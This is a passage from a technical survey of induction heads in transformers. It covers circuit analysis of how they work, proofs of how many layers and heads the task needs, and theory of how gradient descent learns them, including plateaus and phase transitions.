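The 35% for the simple circuit is close to 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51, or 0.36, so the errors in its three parts seem to have compounded. The measure isn't a true fraction (it can be negative or exceed 100%), and scrubbing can insert false information as well as remove real information, so the 35% doesn't mean that the other 65% of what the heads do is something other than induction.

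The query is an example of this. Three first-layer heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. In the first layer, every copy of a token supplies the same value, so these heads deliver the current token to the query by a second route. Scrubbing replaced what they delivered with a token from another text. When the researchers instead treated these three heads as always attending to the current position, the query recovered 97% using just the last three tokens. So the query depends mainly on recent tokens, as the circuit requires, but those tokens reach it by more routes than the simple diagram includes.

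The previous-token head also didn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe took up two tokens, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". Irregularities like this are easy to miss when we look only at the largest terms in the weights.

### Matching through the query

The K-composition version of the circuit moves a token, but the circuit can also work by moving a position. Li and colleagues describe both versions step by step, and for the sequence A B C A the two compare as follows.

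| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer head | At B, attends to the previous position | At the second A, attends to the first A |
| What it copies | The token A | The position, 1 |
| Query in the second layer | A | Position 1, shifted to 2 |
| Matching key | The copy of A stored at B | Position 2 |
| Value | B | B |

The Q-composition version stores a pointer at the second A and then adds one to it, which is why Elhage and colleagues call this kind of routine pointer arithmetic. With sinusoidal position vectors, the addition is a rotation. If pⱼ is the vector for position j, a fixed matrix R turns each pⱼ into pⱼ₊₁. Let D be the W_OV matrix of the first-layer head, which adds Dp₁ to the stream at the second A. The induction head's score for position j then includes

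(Dp₁)ᵀ W_QK pⱼ

If Dᵀ W_QK acts like Rᵀ on position vectors, this score equals (Rp₁)·pⱼ, or p₂·pⱼ, which is highest at j = 2. The second A also matches itself in the first layer, which adds a pointer to position 4. The shift turns this into a pointer to position 5, which doesn't exist yet, so the main harm is some extra score for position 4, whose vector is similar to that of position 5.

Q-composition requires position information in the values, since the first-layer head has to copy it. Elhage and colleagues' models add position vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, so the information can guide attention but can't move between positions. Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use, has the same effect. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream itself, so its architecture allows pointer arithmetic. The walkthrough *Induction heads* reports that heads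 that use pointer arithmetic seem to form less easily than K-composition heads. It adds that a model without position vectors in its stream could in principle recompute positions and use those, but reports no known evidence that any model does.

Matching and copying scores don't distinguish the K-composition and Q-composition versions, because the head attends to B and copies it in both, so the 0.96 for GPT-2's best head is not evidence for either. Activation patching could distinguish them, since changing the first layer's output at B should disrupt a K-composition head, while changing it at the second A should disrupt a Q-composition head.

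### Longer prefixes

Matching on a single token often leaves several candidates. In X A B Y A C X A, the final A has two earlier occurrences, one followed by B and one by C. A head that compares only the current token blends B and C, as with Ben's two colours earlier. The X before the final A makes B the better prediction, because the first A also followed an X.

To use this, the model needs the previous token on the query side and the token two places back on the key side. If matching A adds 5 to the score and matching X adds another 2, B's position gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of C's, or about 0.88 against 0.12.

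In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw first-layer heads that attend a little further back than the previous token, and suggested that these heads help induction heads match on more than one token. The scrubbing experiment supports this idea, since allowing the last three tokens raised the recovered loss from 62% to 76%. Saanum (2025) found something similar in the much larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, where some induction heads use the tokens before the match to choose between tied candidates. Others prefer the most recent candidate or the earliest.

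### A comparison with human memory

The Q-composition circuit resembles a psychological model of how people recall lists. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a word that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a context vector that drifts as the list goes by:

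tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βtᵢᴵᴺ

Here tᵢᴵᴺ is the context that word i brings with it, β controls how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps its length at 1. CMR stores each word with the context that came just before it, using two outer-product memories. One maps words to contexts and the other maps contexts to words. To continue from a word, CMR retrieves the word's old context, updates it, and uses the result to retrieve another word. When β = 1 and only the words' pre-existing contexts feed the update, it recalls the list in order. With a smaller β, contexts overlap, so it sometimes skips to a nearby word.

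Li and colleagues point out that this is the Q-composition routine with contexts in place of positions. The word-to-context memory corresponds to the first-layer head, and the context-to-word memory to the induction head. But CMR's memories don't include a softmax, and CMR must update its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer assigns positions to all its tokens at once.

They then measured how closely real heads follow CMR. Each prompt was a shuffled list of 100 common words, given twice. For each word in the second copy, they recorded a head's attention scores, before softmax, for the positions within five of that word's first occurrence. They averaged the scores at each relative position and fitted CMR's parameters to the resulting curve. GPT-2's best-matching head showed both human tendencies, with higher scores for nearby positions and for positions after the word. GPT-2 heads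 with high matching scores and positive copying scores also tended to fit CMR better.

In GPT-2, most heads in the middle layers fitted CMR well. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, the heads that fitted well were mostly 50% to 80% of the way through the layers in models with under a billion parameters. They were more spread out in larger models. The heads that matched CMR best had fitted values of β similar to the 0.5 to 0.8 found in studies of human recall.

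The resemblance is real, but it is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism. The search tried 4,620 combinations of three parameters, along with a temperature, to fit 11 averaged scores per head. Some heads that fitted well were not induction heads; they attended most to the earlier copy of the current word. The scores were also taken before the softmax, which suppresses small differences. A head with a matching score of 0.96 gives almost none of its attention to the neighbouring words that make the curve look human. Li and colleagues leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

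There is better evidence that induction heads cause the recall-like behaviour in the outputs. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 models of several sizes tend to continue lists from their context in the original order, and that ablating the induction heads eliminated this tendency.

### How far the reading extends

Olsson and colleagues describe the earlier work as giving a "near-complete account" of small attention-only models. This is fair if it means that every path through such a model can be written out and examined. With the attention patterns held fixed, a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 paths from input to output: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two heads. The description would be too strong for the simple two-head circuit, as the scrubbing results show. Even the complete list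 of paths isn't an explanation that a person could keep in mind, since each path has a table with billions of entries.

The same method becomes impractical in larger models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through its attention heads alone. It also has feed-forward networks, and we can't multiply matrices through their nonlinear functions. Elhage and colleagues put these networks at two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They expected to be able to read less than the remaining third of a large model, because many heads interact with the feed-forward networks.

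Even a head's copying score is less informative in such a model. W_U W_OV W_E describes a head that reads raw token embeddings and writes directly to the output, but a head in a middle layer reads a stream that earlier layers have changed, and later layers process what it writes.

This is why Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that readers often wrongly take that definition to imply the two-layer mechanism. The essay also notes that repeated random tokens leave a head little to do except induction, so the test may miss what the head mainly does in ordinary text. Four heads in GPT-2 small are in the top tenth for both matching and copying. When the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, two of these heads write the name to the output, and the other two supply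 information that later heads use to choose it.

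## Proofs of what depth and size allow

The induction circuit uses its whole first layer to copy each token one position along. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that a network without this layer must be very large to do the same task, which is to output, for every token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, width m and p bits of precision per number does this correctly on every input of length n, then hmp must be at least proportional to n. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only as log n, provided the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

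### Why one small layer fails

The proof turns a one-layer network into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of k bits. Bob has a number i between 1 and k and wants to know bit i. Alice may send Bob one message, and he can't reply. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would sometimes be wrong about a bit on which they differ.

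They now build an input for the network by alternating their symbols, Bob's first, and adding a question mark at the end. Bob writes a question mark just before the bit he wants and 0 everywhere else. If Alice has 0 1 1 0 and Bob wants the third bit, the input is

0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is Alice's third bit, so a network that solves the task outputs 1 at the last position.

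Alice and Bob each know only part of the input, but they need very little communication to run one attention layer on it. The query comes from the final question mark, which both of them know. Each key and value depends only on its own token and position. The output of a head is therefore

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

where A is the sum of the values at Alice's positions, each multiplied by e to the power of its score, and Z_A is the sum of those powers. B and Z_B are the same sums over the remaining positions. Alice sends A/Z_A, which is m numbers, and log Z_A, which is one more, rounding each to a few times p bits. Bob fills in his own sums and computes the output. For all h heads together, her message is at most a constant times hmp bits long. It must have at least k bits, and k is (n − 1)/2, so hmp has to grow in proportion to n.

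The argument allows any computation on a single position before and after the attention step. A bigger feed-forward network would therefore not help.

The argument does not work for a transformer with two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each of Bob's symbols into the residual stream at the next position, which belongs to Alice. The second-layer keys and values at that position then depend on both people's symbols, so Alice can no longer compute her sums alone.

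### When one layer is enough

Lookup doesn't always need a second layer. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)* (Strobl, Angluin and Frank, 2025) studies inputs that list a function's values on n items and end with one of those items as a query, for which the network must return the function's value. A small one-layer network can do this for some layouts of the list but not for others. "Small" means that heads × width × precision grows no faster than a power of log n.

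| Layout | Small one-layer network |
|---|---|
| Key and value at the same position, in any order | Exists |
| Values only, in a fixed order | Exists |
| Keys and values at alternate positions, keys in a fixed order | Exists |
| Keys and values at alternate positions, keys in any order | Impossible |

When each key and its value share a position, Strobl and colleagues' construction needs one head and a width of 4. It represents item number j by the point at angle 2πj/n on a circle. Each position stores the key's point in two coordinates and the value's point in the other two. The head compares the query with the key's point and copies the value's point. The matching key scores 1, and every other key scores at most 1 − 1/n².

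The construction uses hard attention, which selects the highest-scoring key however small its margin. With 1,000 items, the right key scores 1 and the closest wrong keys score about 0.99998. A softmax head would have to multiply its scores by roughly 270,000 to put 99% of its weight on the right key.

If the keys come in a fixed order, a value's position identifies its key, so the position vector can serve as the key. But in a text like "Cleo blue Ana red Ben green Ben", the names could have come in a different order, so a first layer has to copy each name to its colour's position, as in the induction circuit. Two layers of width 7 with one head each are enough.

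For one layer, Strobl and colleagues adapted the Alice-and-Bob argument and got

hmp ≥ (1/3) n log₂ n

where n is now the number of items in the table. The extra factor of log₂ n appears because each value is one of n items instead of a single bit. They also bounded the error of networks that are too small. If 3hmp is only half of n log₂ n, the network is wrong at least a sixth of the time on random functions, once n is large enough.

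These bounds rule out little for short inputs. A layer like those in Elhage and colleagues' models, with 12 heads and a width of 768, has hmp = 147,456, assuming 16-bit numbers. The inequality rules it out only for tables of more than about 30,000 entries. Each head actually carries 64 numbers, and counting only those lowers the limit to about 3,200. The theorem therefore can't explain why such a layer would fail on a table of 20 entries.

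A large enough single layer can solve the task. Strobl and colleagues construct one of width 2n + 2, which reserves a coordinate for every position. Its one attention head spreads its attention so that the output contains the entire input, and a very large feed-forward network, rather than the head, works out the answer.

### Chains of lookups

In k-hop lookup, the result of each lookup is the key for the next. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, with one head per layer and a fixed width. For eight hops that makes five layers. Take this sequence of 17 tokens:

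h i g h f g e f d e c d b c a b a

The first hop goes from the final "a" to the previous "a", at position 15, and then to the "b" that follows it at position 16. The second hop finds the previous "b" and moves to the "c" after it, at position 14. Continuing this way, the eighth hop reaches "i" at position 2. A network that made one hop per layer after its first layer would need nine layers. A network can use fewer layers by repeatedly doubling the number of hops each pointer spans.

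| After layer | Hops per pointer | Pointer at position 17 | Pointer at the position it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 (b) | 14 (c) |
| 3 | 2 | 14 (c) | 10 (e) |
| 4 | 4 | 10 (e) | 2 (i) |
| 5 | 8 | 2 (i) | not needed |

The first two layers form an induction circuit, except that every position stores the location of its match as well as the token it retrieved. In each later layer, a position attends to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there. For example, position 17 first points to 16. In the next three layers, it copies a pointer to 14 from position 16, a pointer to 10 from position 14, and a pointer to 2 from position 10.

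Doubling works because all positions extend their pointers at the same time, including many whose pointers are not needed for the answer. Like the pointer-arithmetic version of the induction circuit, it also requires the values to carry positions, which some position encodings prevent.

Sanford and colleagues also argue that the depth has to grow as log k for networks of limited size, but this depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that many computers exchanging messages in rounds, each with much less memory than the whole input, need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Such computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, so a much shallower transformer for k-hop lookup would let them tell the rings apart in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

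Chen and colleagues avoided the conjecture by using a stricter communication model. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes how this model turns an L-layer transformer with masked attention into a protocol with L rounds and messages of at most 2hmp bits. Chen and colleagues proved that such a transformer can compose L functions only if its width grows as a power of the input length.

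This is consistent with the doubling construction because the causal mask makes the order of the text matter. In k-hop lookup, each hop lands earlier in the text, so every position can attend to the one its pointer leads to. If the text lists functions in the order of their use, an entry in the first table can't attend to the second table, so the number of hops each pointer covers can't double.

### Matching more than one token

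Researchers study longer matches with text from a Markov chain of order k, where the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous k tokens. If every input comes from a new chain, a good way to predict the next token is to find every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and count which tokens followed. A kth-order induction head supports this by attending most to exactly the positions whose k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the input.

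Published answers about how many layers and heads this takes differ because they rest on different assumptions. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves all the results in this table except the last, which comes from *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025).

| Layers | Heads | Kind of network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | Standard, limited precision | Heads or width must grow almost in proportion to input length, for k ≥ 3 |
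| 2 | At most k − 3 in the first layer | Attention only, with first-layer attention that depends on position alone | Can't form a kth-order induction head |
| 2 | k in the first layer | Attention only | Works |
| ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1 | 1 per layer | Attention only | Works |
| 3 | 1 per layer | With feed-forward networks and layer normalization | Works |
| 2 | 1 per layer | With feed-forward networks and layer normalization | Works |

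(Rajaraman and colleagues state the logarithmic result without the "+ 1". That would mean a single layer for k = 1, and for k = 15 it would violate their own lower bound. Their formula seems to count only the layers that gather context and not the one that does the matching.)

In the attention-only constructions, each early head fetches from a position a fixed distance back. Each position keeps its own information and adds what the layer's H heads fetch, so one layer can make the stretch of text each position covers H + 1 times as long. Starting from single tokens, a layer with k heads covers the current token and the k before it. With one head per layer, the coverage doubles at each layer.

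The lower bound for two layers applies only if the early attention patterns ignore content, as they roughly did in a small network that Rajaraman and colleagues trained. It also applies only to forming a kth-order induction head, and a network might predict the next token correctly in some other way.

Networks with feed-forward layers and layer normalization can use just one head because they can pack k tokens into one vector. Suppose the vocabulary is A and B, and k = 2. Give the most recent token a weight of 1 and the one before it a weight of 2. The context A B becomes (2, 1), and A A becomes (3, 0). Every context gets a different vector, but a matching context doesn't always have the highest dot product. The vector (2, 1) scores 5 with itself and 6 with (3, 0), so the head would attend more to the wrong context. Layer normalization can fix this by scaling both vectors to length 1, which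 changes the scores to 1 and about 0.89.

Each position needs a query vector that packs together the k tokens up to and including the current one, and a key vector that packs together the k tokens before the current one. The three-layer construction uses one layer to compute each vector and a third to match queries with keys. The two-layer construction uses attention to compute only the key vector. Its feed-forward network then turns the key vector into the query vector by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. The vectors weight tokens by powers of 3, so the oldest token outweighs all the others combined and is easy to identify.

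This saves heads and layers but requires high precision. For example, two eight-token contexts might both start with seven A's, with one ending in B and the other in C. With powers of 3, their normalized vectors have a dot product only about 0.0000001 below 1. A softmax head would have to multiply its scores by tens of millions to separate the two contexts. According to both papers, the number of bits per weight should therefore grow in proportion to k.

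### What a recurrent model has to store

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, whereas recurrent models, including LSTMs and newer state-space models such as Mamba, keep only a fixed-size state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on copying a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D.

A two-layer transformer can copy a string by working like an induction head with a long prefix. It finds the earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and outputs the token that followed. It can go wrong only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the original string. For a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of size D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. For 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of 26, matching on six letters keeps the error below 0.4%. The transformer's width needs to grow only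 as log L.

The proof for the recurrent model is a counting argument. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so it can copy at most as many different strings as it has possible states. If the state holds fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits, the model fails on more than half of all strings. This holds for any number of weights and any amount of time spent on each update, so neither can make up for a small state.

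The memory a transformer needs for its stored keys and values also grows in proportion to L. Jelassi and colleagues note that this is close to the least memory any model could use for copying.

The bound is also easy to satisfy for short inputs. The 1,000 letters need about 4,700 bits, which would fit into 147 numbers of 32 bits each. The associative-recall lists in Graves and colleagues' experiment had at most 108 bits, which would fit into four. So their LSTM probably didn't fail for lack of raw storage, although an LSTM may be unable to use every bit of its state.

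Chains of lookups are limited by the number of rounds of communication as well as by storage. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) considers protocols that pass messages in L rounds to compose K functions on N items. If K is at least L + 3 and K − L is odd, the messages must be at least a constant times N/((L + 1)K²) long. So when there are too few rounds for the length of the chain, the messages must grow with the size of the tables.

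### How many heads one layer needs

The one-layer bounds so far allow a network to compensate for missing depth with width or precision. Two papers from 2026 show that neither width nor precision can replace heads in a layer without a feed-forward network. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple task. The input consists of two items, a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token, and the network must output the item the selector indicates.

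One head can't do this for both (a, b) and (b, a). Its output is a weighted sum, so the pair and the selector make separate contributions to the preference for a over b. Call these contributions P for the pair (a, b), P′ for (b, a), and S₁ and S₂ for the selectors. The softmax denominator is positive and doesn't affect the sign of the total. The four correct answers require

- P + S₁ > 0 and P + S₂ < 0
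- P′ + S₁ < 0 and P′ + S₂ > 0

The first line implies that S₁ is greater than S₂, and the second line implies the opposite. The argument doesn't depend on width or precision.

Two heads succeed with a width of 5 because each head has its own softmax denominator. One head favours the first position and the other favours the second. The selector lowers its own score in the head for the wanted position, which leaves more of that head's attention for the wanted item.

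The same argument shows that one head in one attention-only layer can't do 2-hop lookup. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye extend it to any number of heads in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026). With k heads, such a layer can determine whether the number of 1s among k bits is odd, but it can't do this for k + 1 bits, nor can it do (k + 1)-hop lookup. Eight hops therefore need at least eight heads in a single attention-only layer, whereas the doubling construction uses five layers with one head each.

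These theorems depend on the layer having no feed-forward network. Strobl and colleagues' wide one-layer construction has only one head, but it avoids the problem by doing the lookup in its feed-forward network. Yang and colleagues list a recipe for simulating several heads with one. The theorems imply that any such recipe must use something that a single attention-only layer lacks, such as extra layers.

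Tesfaye and colleagues also study how accurate a single head can be when it can't be perfect. If the inputs include every pair in both orders, some setting of the weights gets at least 75% right, but the one-head networks they trained did worse. For an arbitrary collection of pairs, the best achievable accuracy depends on the largest subset without a cycle. Finding that subset is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient training method, including gradient descent, that finds the best weights in every case.

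### Whether training reaches the construction

The impossibility proofs apply to trained networks too, but the constructions don't show that training will find the weights they describe. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity "a necessary but not sufficient condition for trainability". Jelassi and colleagues' theorems don't establish whether transformers learn to copy, so they tested this by experiment.

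Many of the constructions are also unlike anything training would obviously produce. The circle code and the packed contexts need very large scores to work with softmax. Strobl and colleagues' constructions use a different network for each table size, and Yang and colleagues let the weights depend on a maximum input length. But a trained network has one set of weights for all lengths. Even if it learns the intended routine on short inputs, these theorems don't imply that the same weights will work on longer ones.

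*What One Cannot, Two Can* includes a proof about gradient descent, but only for k = 1. In the proof, gradient descent trains the first layer's position scores and then a single number that sets the sharpness of the second layer's attention. Everything else is already fixed at suitable values.

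## Theory of how gradient descent reaches or misses the induction circuit

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how a small change in that weight alone would affect the loss. This makes the induction circuit hard to learn, because its two heads are useful only together. A previous-token head that copies A to B's position doesn't improve any prediction until a later head uses the copy, and the later head has nothing to match until the earlier one has written it. Early in training, the gradient therefore pushes only weakly toward forming either head.

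### A loss that contains a product

The induction head's matching score contains the matrix W_QK P, in which its own weights multiply those of the previous-token head. A loss with only two weights has the same difficulty. Let a be the strength of the previous-token head and b the strength of the induction head's matching, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully formed, and let

L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)²

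The gradients are

∂L/∂a = −b(1 − ab) and ∂L/∂b = −a(1 − ab)

Both derivatives are zero at a = b = 0, although the loss there is ½ and its minimum is 0, and they are tiny near that point. If a and b are both 0.01, raising a to 0.02 lowers the loss by about 0.0001. If b were already 1, the same change would lower it by about a hundred times as much.

With very small steps, a changes at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

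du/dt = 2u(1 − u), so u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2t))

where u₀ is the starting product and t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Starting value of a and b | Time until ab = 0.1 | Further time until ab = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 12.7 | 2.2 |

The loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.405 during the first period, then to 0.005 during the second. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau, roughly in proportion to log(1/a), but the drop always takes the same time. The product grows by a nearly constant factor per unit of time throughout the plateau, so the weights don't change suddenly when it ends. The loss changes visibly only once the product is no longer tiny.

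The plateau disappears if one of the strengths is already in place. With a held at 1 and b starting at 0, the loss is ½e^(−2t), which falls fastest at the start. If the weights start with opposite signs and equal magnitudes, such as a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, both shrink toward zero and training stalls there. If the magnitudes differ slightly, the weights instead reach a solution with ab = 1, where both are positive or both are negative. In a larger network, initial weights can similarly influence which of several competing circuits forms.

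The toy loss is too pessimistic in one respect. Softmax makes an untrained attention head attend to all positions about equally, so its output is an average that includes the right token. This gives training a weak signal to start from.

### The order in which the parts form

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) tracked how training uses this signal. Their sequences of 256 characters followed the character-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, except that each trigger character was always followed by the same output character within a sequence, chosen afresh for each sequence. After a trigger's first occurrence, an induction head can predict its output with certainty. A standard two-layer transformer reached at least 95% accuracy on these outputs, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

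To see when each matrix was learned, they simplified the network. They froze the embeddings and most value and output matrices at random values, and trained only four matrices: the matching matrix of each attention layer, the output matrix of the second layer, and a linear feed-forward layer. In one experiment they removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the predictable outputs, and froze selected matrices for the first 300 iterations.

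The matching matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned to turn a retrieved character into a prediction of that character. The output matrix could learn this while both heads still attended almost uniformly. The correct character is certain to have appeared earlier in the sequence, whereas any other character may not have, so the average over the context contains slightly more of the correct character than chance would give. Predictions from this average are poor but good enough to train the output matrix.

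The model learned the second layer's matching next and the previous-token head last, so the circuit forms from the output backwards. The second layer's matching was easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the previous-token head was with the second layer frozen, though training the layers together seemed to help both. The previous-token head learned early positions much faster than late ones, probably because finding a trigger's first occurrence is enough and that occurrence usually comes early.

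When all four matrices were trained together on the full text, the network learned the ordinary character-pair statistics before it learned the circuit. Training with more varied output characters made the circuit more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps on unlimited data can build the circuit in a simplified setting, with one step each for the output matrix, the second layer's matching and the first layer's matching. The proof takes these steps in the observed order. It therefore shows that each step has enough signal, but the evidence that training follows this order comes from the experiments.

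### Why longer contexts delay the circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the order and timing instead of imposing them. The network receives a list of N item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries a rearranged copy of that vector, so a first-layer head can learn to connect the two.

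Their network has two attention layers with one head each, then a linear output. It has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item vector. They used symmetry to prove that if all weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace. Rotating all the items leaves the data distribution, and therefore the average gradient, unchanged. The only square matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity, so each D × D block of weights that acts on items can change by only one number, the multiple. Similar arguments cover the labels and positions.

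In their experiments, just three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to its item.
- β makes the query match the item that was copied to the label.
- γ turns the retrieved label into the output.

Training only these three gave almost the same learning curve, but learning was slightly faster. To prove a result about timing, Muşat and colleagues then let only α, β and γ change, made all input vectors perpendicular, and always queried the last pair.

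With N = 10, the input has 21 vectors. At the start, the second head returns their average, in which the correct label has a weight of 1/21. Raising γ helps only a little, because the best multiple of this average reduces the squared error by only about 4%. The gradient for γ is proportional to 1/N, so the time γ takes to grow is proportional to N.

The gradient for β is weaker because it is reduced twice. The first head's average at the correct label contains 20 vectors, so the item contributes only 1/20 of it. Softmax then spreads the second head's attention over 21 positions, so a small increase in one score raises its weight by only about a twentieth as much. Together, these reductions make the gradient proportional to 1/N². Once β has grown, the previous-token step strongly affects the loss, and α grows quickly.

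According to the theorem, γ always emerges first, then β, then α, and the total time grows as N², so doubling a long context makes it about four times as long. In the toy loss, smaller starting strengths increase the time only logarithmically, but in the theorem's setting dilution also slows the strengths' growth.

Bietti and colleagues observed the same backwards order, but starting at zero partly forces it. While γ is zero, changes in attention can't affect the output, so α and β have no gradient. A network with sizeable random weights would have some gradient in every layer from the start, and the theorem doesn't cover the order or timing of learning in such a network.

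### Plateaus at simpler predictions

The toy loss has one plateau, but the loss often has several when networks learn to match longer contexts. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied this in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, using sequences that each come from a new Markov chain. A network can predict the next token in such a sequence by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. A unigram estimator ignores the last tokens and counts how often each token occurs, a bigram estimator matches the last token (as a simple induction head does), and a trigram estimator matches the last two.

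They trained a two-layer attention-only network, with two heads in the first layer, on trigram data with five possible tokens and sequences of 32. At first both heads spread their attention over all earlier tokens. The loss then settled on a plateau with both heads attending to the previous token, which gives bigram predictions. Much later, one head shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss dropped again.

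Their theorem explains why training slows down at the bigram stage. Suppose B follows A 90% of the time when X comes before A, but only 10% of the time when Y does, and both contexts are equally common. A bigram predictor gives B a probability of 50% in both contexts, which is 40 points too low after X A and 40 points too high after Y A. If a small weight change can respond only to A, it shifts both predictions by the same amount, and to first order the gain in one context cancels the loss in the other. The average gradient is therefore zero even though the predictions are poor.

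A network could improve by looking one token further back, but this again takes two changes. In Varre and colleagues' construction, the head that would fetch the extra token writes nothing, and the second layer has no weights for reading its output. Changing either alone has no effect, just as changing a has no effect when b = 0. The theorem covers every estimator that matches fewer tokens than the data require. It is exact only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely sharp attention, so for real networks these points are "near-stationary", with small gradients.

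This describes the loss at certain points but not the path training takes between them. It doesn't give the length of a plateau or explain why training matched the previous token first. Under some further assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two places back is also near-stationary, and in this kind of data that token is on average at least as informative as the previous one.

### An abrupt change in a single head

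Two heads that depend on each other can produce a sudden drop, but so can a single head. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) isolated the previous-token step by training a one-layer, single-head network to output, at every position, the token before it. The training data supplied the right answer directly.

The theory is Bayesian and doesn't model the steps of an optimizer. It starts with a probability distribution over weights, conditions it on P training examples, and finds the most probable attention pattern. Assuming a very wide network and long sequences, the possible patterns can be described by two quantities, the strength of uniform attention and the strength of attention to the previous token.

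With softmax, the uniform and previous-token patterns are separate optima. As P grows, the previous-token pattern becomes more probable, and it overtakes the uniform pattern at about 300 examples in their setting. The most probable pattern jumps directly from one to the other, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the uniform pattern appears first and the previous-token pattern then strengthens gradually. Experiments with Bayesian sampling and with ordinary training by the Adam optimizer agreed with both predictions.

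The jump occurs as the amount of data increases, whereas the plateaus described by Bietti and colleagues and by Muşat and colleagues occur over training time. A network could cross the threshold of 300 examples and still take a long time to find the better pattern. Lavie and colleagues also point out that formulas for how emergence time grows can't be used to tell a true jump from a fast but continuous change. So a sudden drop in loss during training is not, by itself, evidence that learning had stalled because two parts each depended on the other.

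### Tasks with no partial signal

The induction circuit is slow to form, but uniform attention gives training a useful starting point. For other routines, a small part of the input carries no useful information about the answer. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, measure this with the globality degree, which is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, carry non-negligible information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means that the information shrinks no faster than some inverse power of the input length.

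Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n vertices that is either one cycle of length 2n or two cycles of length n. The network must output whether two given vertices are connected. These vertices are n edges apart if there is one cycle and in different cycles if there are two.

Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so counting neighbours doesn't distinguish them. Any n − 1 edges also look statistically the same, because closing a short cycle or joining the two vertices takes at least n edges. The globality degree is therefore at least n. A single lookup has a globality degree of at most 3. The final token and two adjacent earlier tokens are enough, because the first of the pair sometimes matches the final token, and the second is then the answer.

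Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on the cycle task. The amount of training they needed grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model had not learned the task for n = 7 or above after 100,000 iterations, each with 512 new examples. On a seemingly easier version, which used random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy in about 2,000 iterations, but further tests suggested that it was relying on the shortcut that vertices with many edges are more likely to be connected.

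They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove the "only if" half for one variant, in which the graph is either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n. A polynomial-size transformer trained by gradient descent from random weights for polynomially many steps does not beat the best constant guess by any useful margin. Yet transformers can represent connectivity tasks like this one if their depth grows as log n.

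The general claim is still a conjecture, and the theorem assumes random position vectors and bidirectional attention. Abbe and colleagues expect that a causal mask, or position vectors that happen to mark the relevant tokens, could make some tasks of higher globality learnable.

### Compositions and the value of easier examples

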